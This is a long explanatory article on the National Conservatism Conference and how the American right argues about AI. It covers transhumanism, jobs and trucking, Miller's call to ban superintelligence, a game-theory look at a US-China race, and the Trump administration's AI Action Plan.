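# The National Conservatism Conference and the American right's debate over AI risk

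## What is the National Conservatism Conference, and what did it say about technology before 2025?

The National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) is a series of political gatherings that the Edmund Burke Foundation, a Washington think tank, has organised since 2019. The foundation's chairman is Yoram Hazony, an Israeli-American political theorist who wrote *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018), and its president is Anna Wellisz. National conservatives put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets and individual choice, and they accept using state power for those ends.

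At the conference's fifth American edition, in Washington on 2–4 September 2025, many speakers attacked AI companies and the race to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many also attacked transhumanism, the view that technology should take people beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. A few defended AI as an American strength. Speakers at the conference had been arguing about technology companies for six years, but mostly about the companies' loyalty to the United States, their power over speech and their effect on children.

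### The movement and its rivals

Hazony started the series in May 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *National conservatives gather in Washington to consolidate movement* (2025), and later conferences met in Rome, Orlando, Miami, Brussels, London and Washington. At the first American conference, in July 2019, he declared independence from neoliberalism, libertarianism and classical liberalism, which he said treat the free and equal individual as "the only thing that matters in politics". Reason's *National Conservatism and the American Identity Crisis* reported the speech and disputed that description of libertarians.

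The foundation set out its ideas in ten principles in June 2022. An essay from the Acton Institute, a religious free-market think tank, treated the text as the movement's confession of faith. In *National Conservatism*, Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues endorse private property and free enterprise and reject socialist planning, but add that "the free market cannot be absolute". They accuse transnational corporations of censoring political speech, spreading pornography and addictive substances, and promoting "obsessive, destructive personal habits". They want public life rooted in Christianity wherever Christians are the majority, with protection for Jews and other minorities and no religious coercion of adults in private life. They also want a "strong but limited" government that has a much smaller administrative apparatus and leaves a good deal to the individual states, but intervenes forcefully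 where it finds lawlessness or "immorality".

The text does not mention AI, but two of its principles can support different positions on it. The text calls for a Cold War-style public research programme, modelled on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on the grounds that China is overtaking the West in fields that matter for defence. Conservatives who want America to build AI fast can cite that passage, while those who distrust the companies building it can cite the passage on corporations. The signatories included the technology investor Peter Thiel, Charlie Kirk of Turning Point USA, and Russell Vought, who went on to run the White House budget office.

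Many conservatives reject all this. On 13 July 2023, 122 signatories led by Avik Roy and John Hood, two think-tank leaders, published a rival statement of "freedom conservatism", which the Washington Free Beacon's *Why Freedom Conservatism Matters* (2023) welcomed as a necessary intervention. The Goldwater Institute's *Goldwater Affirms Timeless Principles of 'Freedom Conservatism'* (2023) reproduces its principles, which make free enterprise the foundation of prosperity and immigration a principal driver of it. They place a legal duty to protect free speech on governments but only a moral one on private institutions, a distinction that clearly matters for social media companies. Roy told The Hill, in *What to watch in the National Conservatism Conference that's shaken the right*, that anyone who subordinates freedom to other goals does not trust people to run their own lives. John Fonte,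 who had signed the 2022 statement, replied in an essay for the Hudson Institute that he agreed with his friends among the freedom conservatives on 95 percent of issues, but that they wrote as if the opponent were still an ordinary Democrat of the 1980s, when it was now a revolutionary progressivism.

The national conservatives had the better of this contest inside the Republican Party, at least if offices are the measure. JD Vance spoke at the 2019 conference, gave a keynote in 2021 while running for the Senate, and addressed the closing dinner on 10 July 2024. Trump chose him as running mate five days later. In 2021 Vance called Hazony "quite influential to me", as the Associated Press, in *National conservatism asserts its dominance in Trump's Washington*, recalled. Devlin (2025), in *National Conservatism Conference Promises Debate Amid Unity*, named other speakers from 2024 who took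 jobs in the second Trump administration:

- Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary
- Stephen Miller, White House deputy chief of staff
- Tom Homan, the official in charge of the border
- Elbridge Colby, under secretary of defense for policy

Rachel Bovard, a board member of the foundation, told The Hill that she had seen ideas put into practice about five years after they were first formulated. Her best example is higher education. Vance attacked universities in his 2021 keynote, and the administration in which he serves has cut their funding and raised taxes on their endowments. Bovard has an interest in making this claim, and the sequence does not prove that the speeches caused the policy, since Trump had his own reasons for disliking universities. But it does make it reasonable to think that people in government are likely to hear arguments made at NatCon.

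### Thiel's charges against Google

AI came up on the first night of the first American conference, 14 July 2019. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who then sat on Facebook's board, gave the opening speech and aimed much of it at Google. Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here's What He Doesn't Get* (2019) printed his three central questions. Thiel asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's "Manhattan Project for AI", and whether senior management believed that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated the company. He then asked whether that belief explained a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military rather than the American one, on the reasoning that China would steal the technology anyway. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask these questions, and not too gently.

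The "Manhattan Project" was DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and Thiel had been an early investor in it. The South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump promises to pursue Peter Thiel's claim that Google has 'treasonous'* noted that Thiel offered no evidence of infiltration. In a Fox News interview the day after his speech, Thiel argued that infiltration was likely because a project with such a name would attract spies and Chinese intelligence was competent enough to have got in.

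Thiel made a fuller case in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, published in the New York Times on 1 August 2019, which relied on public facts. Google had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017. In 2018, after employees revolted, it announced that it would give up Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. The Chinese Communist Party had also written "civil-military fusion" into its constitution, a principle that Thiel read as obliging anyone doing research in China to share it with the army. These facts support a worry that Google's work in Beijing could reach the Chinese military, but they do not show that spies had penetrated the company or that its managers had chosen to serve that military, both of which his speech had insinuated.

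Senior defense officials had already expressed this worry. In March 2019, the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Joseph Dunford, testified that Google's work in China was of "direct benefit" to the Chinese military. Senator Josh Hawley's office publicised their testimony in *Following Google CEO Meeting with President Trump, Senator Hawley Calls on Google* (2019). Dunford meant that the Chinese government can take commercial technology from private firms for its own purposes. Government Executive noted that he never claimed Google was working directly for the Chinese military.

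Google replied to Thiel that it did not work with the Chinese military but did work with the US Defense Department, in areas including cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Trump promised on Twitter that his administration would "take a look". On 24 July the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that he and the president had looked into the matter and knew of no area where Google's work with the Chinese government raised concerns. Hendel (2019) wrote in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump's 'treason' probe threat* that this statement appeared to defuse the president's threat of an investigation. But two days later Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be" national security concerns.

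Critics also asked what Thiel stood to gain. In *The question of 'patriotism' in U.S.-China tech collaboration*, Su (2019) reported the accusation that he was stoking trade tensions for business advantage. In *Peter Thiel Explains the New 'National Conservatism'*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, Doherty (2019) noted that Thiel sat on the board of Facebook, which competed with Google in some respects. Doherty's larger objection was that Thiel's proposals, which also included fraud prosecutions of universities and tariffs on China starting at 25 percent, used the state to punish his enemies in the name of the national interest.

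In 2019, Thiel was concerned with who would control AI. The South China Morning Post reported that he told the conference DeepMind's kind of AI was a potential "military weapon", and that Silicon Valley had been less honest about this than the nuclear physicists of the 1940s. He meant a tool for armies. In the New York Times, he told readers to forget science fiction, doubted that DeepMind was any closer to an AI that could rival humanity, and complained about the narrative of a single "A.I." against all mankind, which he thought distracted from China. That narrative is close to what people now call extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI escapes human control and kills everyone.

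### Children, monopoly and censorship

Two days after Thiel spoke, Vance gave the conference a different reason to distrust Silicon Valley. In the abridged text that First Things published as *Beyond Libertarianism*, he said that neuroscientists could earn far more at Apple or Facebook, "addicting our children to devices and applications that warp their brains", than by looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A libertarian, he said, would accept this as the outcome of free choices. Vance instead treated the spread of opioids, online pornography and addictive apps as the result of political decisions, which politics could reverse. He ended by saying that he could not defend commerce when it was used on his own son in this way. He discussed his scepticism of technology further in an interview at the same event, which the Hudson Institute (2019) published. The speech does not discuss AI,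 but its argument that government may act when a product damages children, even if consumers chose it, applies easily to AI.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican and already one of the Senate's harshest critics of technology companies, also spoke that week. In *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), he attacked a "cosmopolitan" elite whose loyalties lay with the world rather than the country, and called for a challenge to the economic concentration that stifles small producers. In the prepared text, he does not name Google or Facebook and mentions Silicon Valley only as a place where the elite finds jobs. He had discussed the industry in a May speech at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. According to his office's summary, *Senator Hawley's Hoover Institution speech raises the stakes* (2019), he accused investors in social media of betting on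 users' addiction and compared the business to financial arbitrage, with attention as the thing traded.

At the July 2024 conference, AI was discussed in a breakout session called "High Tech and the Nation". Kara Frederick, a former Facebook employee who directed technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, told the audience that conservatives needed their own "affirmative vision for AI". According to the Daily Signal, she wanted American companies to build their values into large language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots, so that the rest of the world would have an alternative to Chinese models with socialist values built in. At home, she wanted a digital bill of rights to protect the ability of families and individuals to "process and compute as they see fit". She said that machines could not have the divine spark, but that people, made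 in God's image, could and should bend machines to their will.

Her fellow panellists were gloomier. Andrzej Zybertowicz, a Polish sociologist and adviser to Poland's president, argued that digital media had degraded social life and the mind, and called for a confrontation with the "cyberlords" who run them. Mike Benz, a former State Department official, spoke about censorship, which he traced more to NATO and military funding than to Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. He wanted to bring the military and intelligence use of AI "to heel". Thiel had demanded nearly the opposite in 2019, when he wanted Google to do more for the Pentagon. Frederick later joined the White House as a senior policy adviser.

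### The Thiel wing, the Bannon wing and the visa quarrel

By the summer of 2025, Devlin was writing of these differences as a "Thiel-wing" and a "Bannon-wing", after Thiel and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts *War Room*. The organisers he interviewed described the two men in much the same terms. Will Chamberlain, a vice president of the foundation, said Bannon stood for the populist movement and called Thiel a "heterodox tech figure". The populist right is the part of Trump's coalition that puts workers, borders and tradition first and distrusts large companies. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who support Trump and want rapid technological growth with little regulation.

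Chamberlain thought a common enemy had brought them together. He recalled a speech in which Thiel compared NatCon to the Rebel Alliance in *Star Wars*, whose members disagree with one another but all oppose the Empire, in this case the liberal establishment. Bovard credited both men with seeing early that the governing class had lost touch with the people it governed. She was less sure that the partnership would last, "because we value different things at our core". Wellisz told The Hill that the members themselves were divided. Some conservatives were enthusiastic about AI, while others worried about surveillance and about what technology would do to families and children.

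The coalition first split openly over technology in December 2024, between Trump's election victory and his return to office, in a dispute about immigration. H-1B visas let American companies hire skilled foreign workers, and software firms use them heavily. Price (2024) recounted in *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate* that the fight began when Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, attacked Trump's choice of Sriram Krishnan as an adviser on AI because Krishnan favoured admitting more skilled immigrants. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had picked to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy, answered her. Elon Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, who were in charge of Trump's cost-cutting drive, then joined the industry's side.

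Musk, who had once held an H-1B visa himself, argued that a permanent shortage of excellent engineers was the main limit on Silicon Valley. His opponents said that the visas undercut Americans who could do the same jobs. Bannon called the visa holders "indentured servants" who depressed wages, and blamed "big tech oligarchs" for defending the programme, according to DW. He also called Musk a "toddler", and told Axios, in *Trump sides with Musk in H-1B fight* (2024), that his own earlier post about Big Tech's neglect of Black and Hispanic Americans had helped start the argument. Musk promised to "go to war" for the visas. On 28 December Trump sided with Musk and said he had always liked the visas, although as a candidate in 2016 he had pledged to end the programme.

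At NatCon that July, according to Blaze News, Ramaswamy had told the audience that the America First movement must choose between "national protectionism", which shields workers and manufacturers from foreign competition, and "national libertarianism", which he preferred. He suggested that Vance leaned towards protectionism.

The dispute was over immigration and the influence of tech figures rather than what AI might do. AI came into it through the positions Trump had given Krishnan and Sacks. Still, the dispute led the populists to see the president's new technology advisers as a rival faction that could win. The populists fought with Musk more than with Thiel. Devlin judged that Bannon's relations with Thiel were less bitter than those with Musk, though Bannon had grouped Thiel with Musk and Sacks in one of his tirades.

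The organisers never listed Musk as a speaker for the September 2025 conference. They listed Thiel, but his team told The Daily Signal in early August that he would not speak. Bannon, who had missed the 2024 conference because he was in jail, planned to attend.

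## What case did speakers make against AI at the 2025 conference?

The organisers gave AI two breakout sessions. "AI and the American Soul" took place on the morning of Tuesday 2 September, with the psychologist Geoffrey Miller of the University of New Mexico, Wynton Hall of Breitbart News, the classicist Spencer Klavan, and Jeffrey Tucker, founder of the Brownstone Institute. "Tech and the Future of the Family" followed on Thursday, with Michael Toscano and Clare Morell, who campaign for children's safety online; Tim Estes, founder of AngelQ AI; and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works on AI and was more hopeful than the rest of the panel.

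The family session was the milder of the two. Writing for UnHerd (2025), Fred Bauer found fairly broad agreement there on limiting children's exposure to networked technology through age checks for pornography, phone-free schools and restrictions on AI "companions". Estes blamed the AI companies' business model for an "unprecedented threat" to the human person. Brad Littlejohn, who quoted him in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, pointed out that people can denounce a business model or an ideology without denouncing the technology. On the main stage, speakers began by attacking the ideology.

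### Transhumanism as the enemy

In the opening speech, Rachel Bovard said that conservatism is about human dignity and flourishing, and so "by definition, there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), she also advised any young men of the tech right who liked the idea of gene-optimised, lab-grown babies to throw away their phones and "talk to more girls".

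Her definition of transhumanism included any enhancement of body or mind beyond current limits, so it arguably covers even vaccines. Her conclusion also depends on the premise that enhancing people offends their dignity, which transhumanists reject. Even if the premise is granted, it supports opposing gene-edited children and brain implants, but opposing a program that drafts contracts would require a further argument.

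Joe Allen had already tried to connect AI with transhumanism. The event notice *The Men Behind the Machine* describes him as the transhumanism editor of Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. In *Dark Aeon*, Allen (2023) calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He argues that this merger has already begun, with billions of people using smartphones, and that people will go on to wire their brains to AI systems. AI is central to transhumanism in his account because people are merging with it. He also sees transhumanism as a new religion, with the robot Sophia, which shares its name with a fallen goddess, as its symbol. The theory's weakness is that it makes almost everyone a transhumanist already, so it gives little help in deciding where the merger should stop.

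Bannon has a similar theory. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he described AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design as converging on "enhanced homo sapiens", which would leave parents with "horrible decisions" to make. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reported that by June 2025 he was telling listeners about the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", and that he named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI among them. Allen has argued with opponents as well as allies, and Humanity+'s *Philosophy* lists him in a debate with Max More, a founder of modern transhumanism.

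### Hawley's common man

Josh Hawley gave the most developed version of the argument on the last day, 4 September. He began by comparing the "tech barons" of Silicon Valley to Gilgamesh, the king in the Mesopotamian epic who looks for a plant that will save him from death, finds it and loses it to a serpent. Hawley then argued that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." In his view, America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He argued that transhumanism denies that worth because it sets out to overcome common limits and has no place in its silicon future for people who live by their bodies, such as farmers and construction workers. He also argued that AI threatens the common man's liberty by giving more power to companies that already hold too much.

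For the second step, Hawley relied on the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took this to mean that a few should rule. The phrase seems to be about who understands evolution, but Hawley's reading has some support, because Huxley was a eugenicist who wanted "quality of people, not mere quantity". Hawley had less support for linking Huxley to the engineers of 2025. He said that "untold numbers" of them share Huxley's creed, but gave no evidence of how many do.

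Other conservatives attacked Hawley on this point. In The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, a critic called transhumanism a fringe notion and the rich men who chase long life a harmless joke. The critic said Trump's voters had rallied against open borders, racial preferences and censorship, which were the left's doing. The critic also argued that Hawley needed a frightening enemy to sell policies that favour unions, much as earlier conservatives had used the fear of communism to sell theirs.

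That is a fair objection to what Hawley said about motives. It is a much weaker objection to the third step, because a lorry driver who loses his job to a machine loses it whether or not its designer hopes to live forever. Hawley recognised this himself when he said that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". But if beliefs do not matter, he did not need Huxley, and his case is about jobs and power.

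### Jobs, truckers and unions

Hawley made four groups of demands, which Adams (2025), in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*, reported in part from the speech as he delivered it:

- Most jobs should stay with humans. Only people should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents.
- Americans should have property rights in specific forms of their data and be able to sue companies that use it. Congress should repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.
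- Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and the government should inspect the most advanced AI systems. Binding technical standards should protect minors, and Congress should think seriously about age checks for chatbots.
- Congress should leave the states free to regulate AI while it makes up its own mind.

The first demand is by far the most radical, because it would outlaw the driverless taxis that already carry passengers in several American cities. Hawley defended it by saying that the country has 3.5 million truckers, and more than twice as many people who drive for Uber and similar firms or make deliveries, and that self-driving vehicles "will put them all out of work—near instantly". He didn't say when this would start, so the forecast can't be tested against a particular year, but the claim about speed is easier to judge. Waymo opened its driverless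 taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and people were still driving for Uber there when he spoke. Replacing truckers would also take time, because trucking companies would have to buy or refit their trucks and find someone else to secure the loads.

He also cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Executives may know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they also gain when investors believe their products can do the work of millions of people.

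Supporters of economic growth thought Hawley had left out the benefits of AI. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Luddite's lament*, recalled that in 2019 Hawley had complained that American innovation had shrunk to smartphones and social media, and had asked for cures and space travel instead. Since then, Pethokoukis wrote, the industry had restored America's ability to fly in space, produced a vaccine against the pandemic and built AI models that might help cure diseases. The critic in The American Conservative made an argument more likely to persuade this audience. The critic argued that robots that pick fruit and programs that write code would free America from migrant labour and H-1B visas, so limiting automation would help employers who want cheap foreign workers. The critic did accept protections for children and data, and even "basic regulations" against a machine takeover.

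The point about migrants is good where employers cannot find Americans to do the work. But it does not help the trucker, because a machine can replace him as easily as it can replace a migrant. Neither critic showed that the gains from growth would reach him.

Toscano, who runs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, was more interested in how to bargain over the change. He drew on Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), which argued that the state imposed market society on England and that society then defended itself with factory laws and trade unions. Polanyi called the two together a "double movement". Toscano thinks the same thing is happening with AI, except that both movements are now part of Trump's coalition. He told the conference that the administration must bring both into the government and make them negotiate.

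Nguyen, in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, her report for The Verge, presented this as a call to join forces with labour unions. She quoted Toscano as saying that unions "have a long history of confronting technological change", and wrote that he promised Trump a place among the greatest presidents if he united them with the right. Toscano's essay in Compact, *How Trump Can Save the Future*, makes the promise in almost the same words, but the condition is a settlement between Silicon Valley and everyone who wants protection from it. This is less than an alliance with unions, which would be one party to the talks, along with religious believers and the pro-family movement. He asks for a summit on AI and labour, a national committee on trucking that includes management, a working group on technology and the family, and a council that would bring religious belief into AI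 policy.

Toscano chose trucking because his institute found higher marriage rates among truckers than among men in comparable blue-collar jobs. The job may help men marry, or it may just be that men who want families choose it. Toscano also expects there to be time for contracts, retraining and safety standards, but there would be none if change came "near instantly", as Hawley put it.

The critic in The American Conservative warned that organised labour is a pillar of the left, that its largest unions represent teachers and government workers, and that it backed amnesty for illegal immigrants. But Toscano's model was the Teamsters, the union of truck drivers. The Hill noted that its president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the 2024 Republican convention. O'Brien says he wants to give workers a say in how employers use new technology rather than stop it.

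### Miller's case for a ban

At the "AI and the American Soul" session, Miller said that superintelligence would ruin humanity's chances of survival, as well as education, work, marriage and religion. He argued that governments should immediately shut down all attempts to build it worldwide.

On survival, he gave the standard argument for extinction risk. Engineers do not write modern AI line by line as they write ordinary software. They train networks with more than a trillion internal connections, which nobody can read or check, and so nobody knows how to make a much more capable system share human interests. But Miller had found that audiences shrug at extinction as too speculative, and he spent most of his time on what would happen if the companies got everything they hoped for:

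- Students already use AI to avoid learning, and he had gone back to pencil-and-paper tests. Superintelligent tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area.
- A machine that can do any job can also do any new job that economic growth creates, and would learn it faster than a person could. Families would then live on welfare that AI companies paid for, for as long as those companies chose.
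- Artificial companions would be so attentive that young people would lose interest in each other.
- Developers without a religion would treat superintelligence as a god.

Of these arguments, the one about work best supports a ban, because it follows from the definition of superintelligence. If machines can do everything better and more cheaply than people, the usual reassurance that new jobs will appear does not apply, though people might still pay for some services because a human provides them. The complaint about tutors is the weakest, because a tutor with conservative values would resolve it. Kara Frederick had asked for something like that at the 2024 conference. A commenter on *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, similarly argued that a company can address complaints that AI is "woke" without making its system any safer.

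Miller did not object to all AI. He advises a company that uses it for matchmaking, and he said such narrow tools don't need superintelligence. He wanted the people who build larger systems to be publicly disgraced, and called them "betrayers of our species". Allen interviewed him for *War Room* afterwards. Allen was on neither AI panel, and Nguyen, WORLD and The Daily Signal mention no speech by him, so there is evidence that he covered the conference but none that he spoke at it.

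Miller claimed that the more people know about AI, the higher they put the chance of doom. He said most safety experts put it at 20 percent or more, and he puts it well above 50. When he posted the text of his speech on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, a reader replied that thousands of people at Google, Meta and elsewhere know a great deal about AI and still build it. The reader added that famous researchers make headlines when they become alarmed, but not when they consider the arguments and stay calm.

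Miller then amended the claim to say that the estimate rises with knowledge of AI *risk and safety*. He added that developers' careers and shares discourage them from learning about it. The reader still objected that people who have never thought about the question start near zero, so their estimates can hardly fall, and a rise among them is no evidence about people who already know the subject. The reader also argued that people who are already worried are the ones who go on to study safety.

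The reader made the stronger case in this exchange. Miller cited no survey that follows people as they learn about AI, so the amended claim may describe only who enters the field. But the reader's first point, that people keep building AI, does not show that they think it is safe. A person can believe there is a real risk of catastrophe and still decide that the potential benefits are worth it.

### Would America and China stop racing?

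Governments can reason in the same way, which is part of Miller's answer to the most common objection to a ban, that China would build superintelligence if America did not. He said the two countries are racing off a cliff, not towards a prize. Once both see this, he argued, they will stop, and neither will be tempted to cheat, because whoever cheats goes over the cliff too.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at +50, a disaster at −100 and a world in which nobody races at 0. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, racing is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = +35, so it races. At 20 percent, the figure Miller gave as a minimum for most safety experts, racing is still worth +20. The government prefers a world without a race only if it puts the chance above one third. So Washington and Beijing have to think the danger is very large compared with the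 prize, not just see that it exists.

Even then they may not stop. Suppose that both put the chance of disaster at 50 percent, that a disaster strikes both countries whoever causes it, and that losing the race costs 20. Suppose too that two racers are equally likely to win and together no more dangerous than one. America's expected payoffs are then:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 0 | −60 |
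| America races | −25 | −42.5 |

America does best to do whatever China does. If China races, America runs the risk anyway and might at least win by racing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Miller is right that two frightened governments could settle on stopping and would then have no reason to cheat. But each must believe that the other is equally frightened and has really stopped, which is hard to know without inspections. Miller's call for treaties with aggressive enforcement suggests that he does not expect fear alone to be enough. His case is stronger if a second racer makes disaster much more likely. Once the chance of disaster with two racers passes about 65 percent, America does better to stop even if China does not.

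The critic in The American Conservative assumed that Beijing would carry on and leap ahead. Toscano attacked the China argument from another angle, saying it would require Americans to "part ways with everything", including a happier future for their children. That objection is a reason to consider what Americans would give up to win, but it leaves open what a government should do if it thinks losing would be worse.

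### Bannon's closing speech

In his speech closing the conference on Thursday, Bannon told Trump to cut off China's supply of Iranian oil, send Chinese nationals home, hold firm on tariffs and refuse the technology companies what he called an "AI amnesty", according to the Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference*. He compared the amnesty to Section 230, meaning that the companies wanted to build what they liked without being held responsible for the damage.

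He granted that AI "could have tremendous upsides", but said the country was looking into "a bottomless pit", with a downside that nobody understands. He objected most to who was making the decisions. In Nguyen's version, he did not want "a bunch of folks on the spectrum in Silicon Valley" to make them for the American people, and doubted their loyalty to the United States because some of them talk of belonging to a network rather than a country. The Washington Examiner's shorter version of the sentence omitted the gibe about autism. Both Nguyen and the Examiner reported applause.

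In 2019, Thiel had accused Google of disloyalty and dismissed fears of AI as science fiction. Bannon accused the whole industry of disloyalty and also feared the technology itself. His speech was hard to reconcile with Miller's, because Miller's ban depends on an agreement with Beijing that each side can check, while Bannon wanted a "hard decouple" from China, "starting tomorrow morning".

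## Who on the right defended AI, and how did the press report the split?

The industry's chief defender at the conference was Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which Thiel co-founded and which sells data and AI software to armies, spy agencies and manufacturers. On the first afternoon he sat on "The Need for Heroism", a panel about the culture wars. According to Nguyen, he argued that the founders of technology companies were as heroic as the Founding Fathers and called AI "a uniquely American phenomenon" that could promote the country's values.

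Geoffrey Miller, who had called for a ban on superintelligence that morning, told Sankar from the audience that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism. He said people in the industry were mostly secular globalists who wanted mass unemployment, planned to pay everyone a state income afterwards, and saw humanity as a "bootloader" (a small program that starts a larger one) for superintelligence.

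Sankar conceded part of this. He said Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in AGI, an AI that could match people at any intellectual task. But he argued that AI's development could not be reversed, and that this "doesn't imply a transhumanist future".

### AI as a tool for the worker

Sankar made the case at greater length in a February 2026 article for Fox News, arguing that people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to bring extinction both forget that humans decide what to do with it. He said that a manager using AI can eliminate a job but AI itself cannot. He described shipbuilding suppliers who had used AI to open a third shift, and an intensive-care nurse who had used it to get more time at the bedside. He also said that China's manufacturing productivity grows by 6 percent a year and America's by 0.4 percent. At those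 rates, Chinese productivity would rise by 79 percent in a decade and American productivity by 4 percent.

This argument suits national conservatives better than a general appeal to growth because it begins with factories, deterrence and respect for manual skill, which they already want. The third shift is the best part of the argument, because a shipyard supplier with more orders than skilled workers can use AI to produce more without laying anyone off. The comparison with China is weaker, since a country that is catching up can copy methods that a leading one has to invent.

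Sankar also wrote that AI could make a worker fifty times as productive. An employer would then have to sell fifty times as much to keep everyone on, and few markets could grow that much. He wanted workers to receive the gains in pay and shares, and he blamed policy choices for breaking the link between pay and productivity in the 1970s. If so, restoring it would presumably take policy too, but he said little about which laws would do that. He opposed "AI governance" committees and recommended rapid adoption of AI, from which Palantir would profit.

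Sankar and Miller disagree about whether AI will remain a tool. Sankar's example of the nurse does not answer Miller's warning about systems that people could not control, because Sankar assumed that people would stay in charge.

Dean Ball was more cautious. He had drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House in August 2025. His think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, published his talk to the family session as *Coming in for a Landing* (2025). In it, he said that no institution depends more than the family on the belief that the future will be better, and asked why people would raise children if they knew the future to be bleak. But he also warned, as WORLD reported, that the future he hoped for was "fragile" and that a tiny error could send the country down a badly wrong path.

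The day after the conference, Ball told Nguyen that conservatives' hostility dated from a time when technology companies really had worked to silence them. He said they had trusted Musk's chatbot, Grok, until Musk's company released sexualised companions for it. He thought a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children was possible, but not with people whose real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

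That is a fair complaint about some of the rhetoric, but it does not apply to the other members of his panel, whose proposals were modest. Grok was also not the only cause of the break with Musk, because the populists had already fought him over visas months before its companions appeared.

### Allies on probation

The organisers wanted to keep people like Sankar in the movement. In his opening address, Yoram Hazony warned against purges and said, according to the Washington Examiner, that political success depends on honouring one's coalition partners. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025) quoted him as saying that Trump's side had brought in liberals and "tech bros", "some of them I don't like at all", but that nobody wins elections without a coalition.

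Rachel Bovard set stricter terms for an alliance with the tech right. She thanked it for its support in 2024, then called its donors "billionaire transhumanist Screwtapes", after the senior demon in a novel by C. S. Lewis. She compared them to the serpent in Eden, but said shortly afterwards that conservatives should still want AI engineers in the coalition because "politics is about addition". She also called such alliances short-term and reminded her audience that conservatives had only just escaped "one dead fusionism". Fusionism was the Cold War alliance of free-marketeers and religious traditionalists. Many national conservatives believe it used the traditionalists' votes to enact the free-marketeers' policies.

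Hazony's argument is about how to win elections and leaves open what a government should do about AI. Bovard offers a more useful guide to policy by telling conservatives to take the technologists' support without adopting their aims. But allies who hear that the alliance is temporary have good reason to get what they want quickly, and in September 2025 the technologists already ran the administration's AI policy.

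### The Action Plan

Trump ordered the plan after he returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The administration published it on 23 July 2025, at an event that the hosts of *All-In*, the podcast David Sacks co-presents, helped to stage. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, credited the plan to Sacks and Sriram Krishnan and counted more than 90 recommendations in its 28 pages. They come under three headings:

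- To speed up innovation, the government should loosen federal and state rules that hold AI back, and buy only language models free of ideological bias.
- To build infrastructure, it should help companies put up data centres and supply them with power.
- To lead abroad, it should export American technology to approved countries and restrict China's access to it.

"The consequences of losing the race are unthinkable," Sacks told the audience.

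*Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025), a second article by the same reporter, said in its headline that the agenda left ethics and safety behind. That is right about the plan's priorities but overstates how little it includes on ethics and safety. The plan also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It says that AI should complement workers rather than replace them. It does not address extinction risk as such or propose slowing development.

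National conservatives might have liked much of the plan, which is an industrial policy aimed at China and attacks "woke" AI. But Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'* quoted a Politico report that the plan had set off a backlash from some of the biggest names in the America First movement. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, complained that the president's push threatened states' rights, jobs and water supplies. Toscano's complaint at NatCon about the race with China also applied to the plan.

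Many of the objectors also distrusted the people with influence over the president. On the day of Hawley's speech, Trump hosted two dozen technology leaders for dinner at the White House and sat next to Mark Zuckerberg. In Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025), Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a populist economic think tank, described what he called the "uncharitable read" of the administration's shift, that executives had ingratiated themselves with the White House and were controlling it behind the scenes. By November, Axios judged that the populists were losing momentum.

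### Sacks against the "doomers"

In a post on X in August 2025, Sacks wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said people who warned of catastrophe had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become godlike. Instead, he argued, several companies' models were close in ability and kept overtaking one another. He also thought predictions of mass job losses were overblown, because the models needed people to prompt them heavily and check their work.

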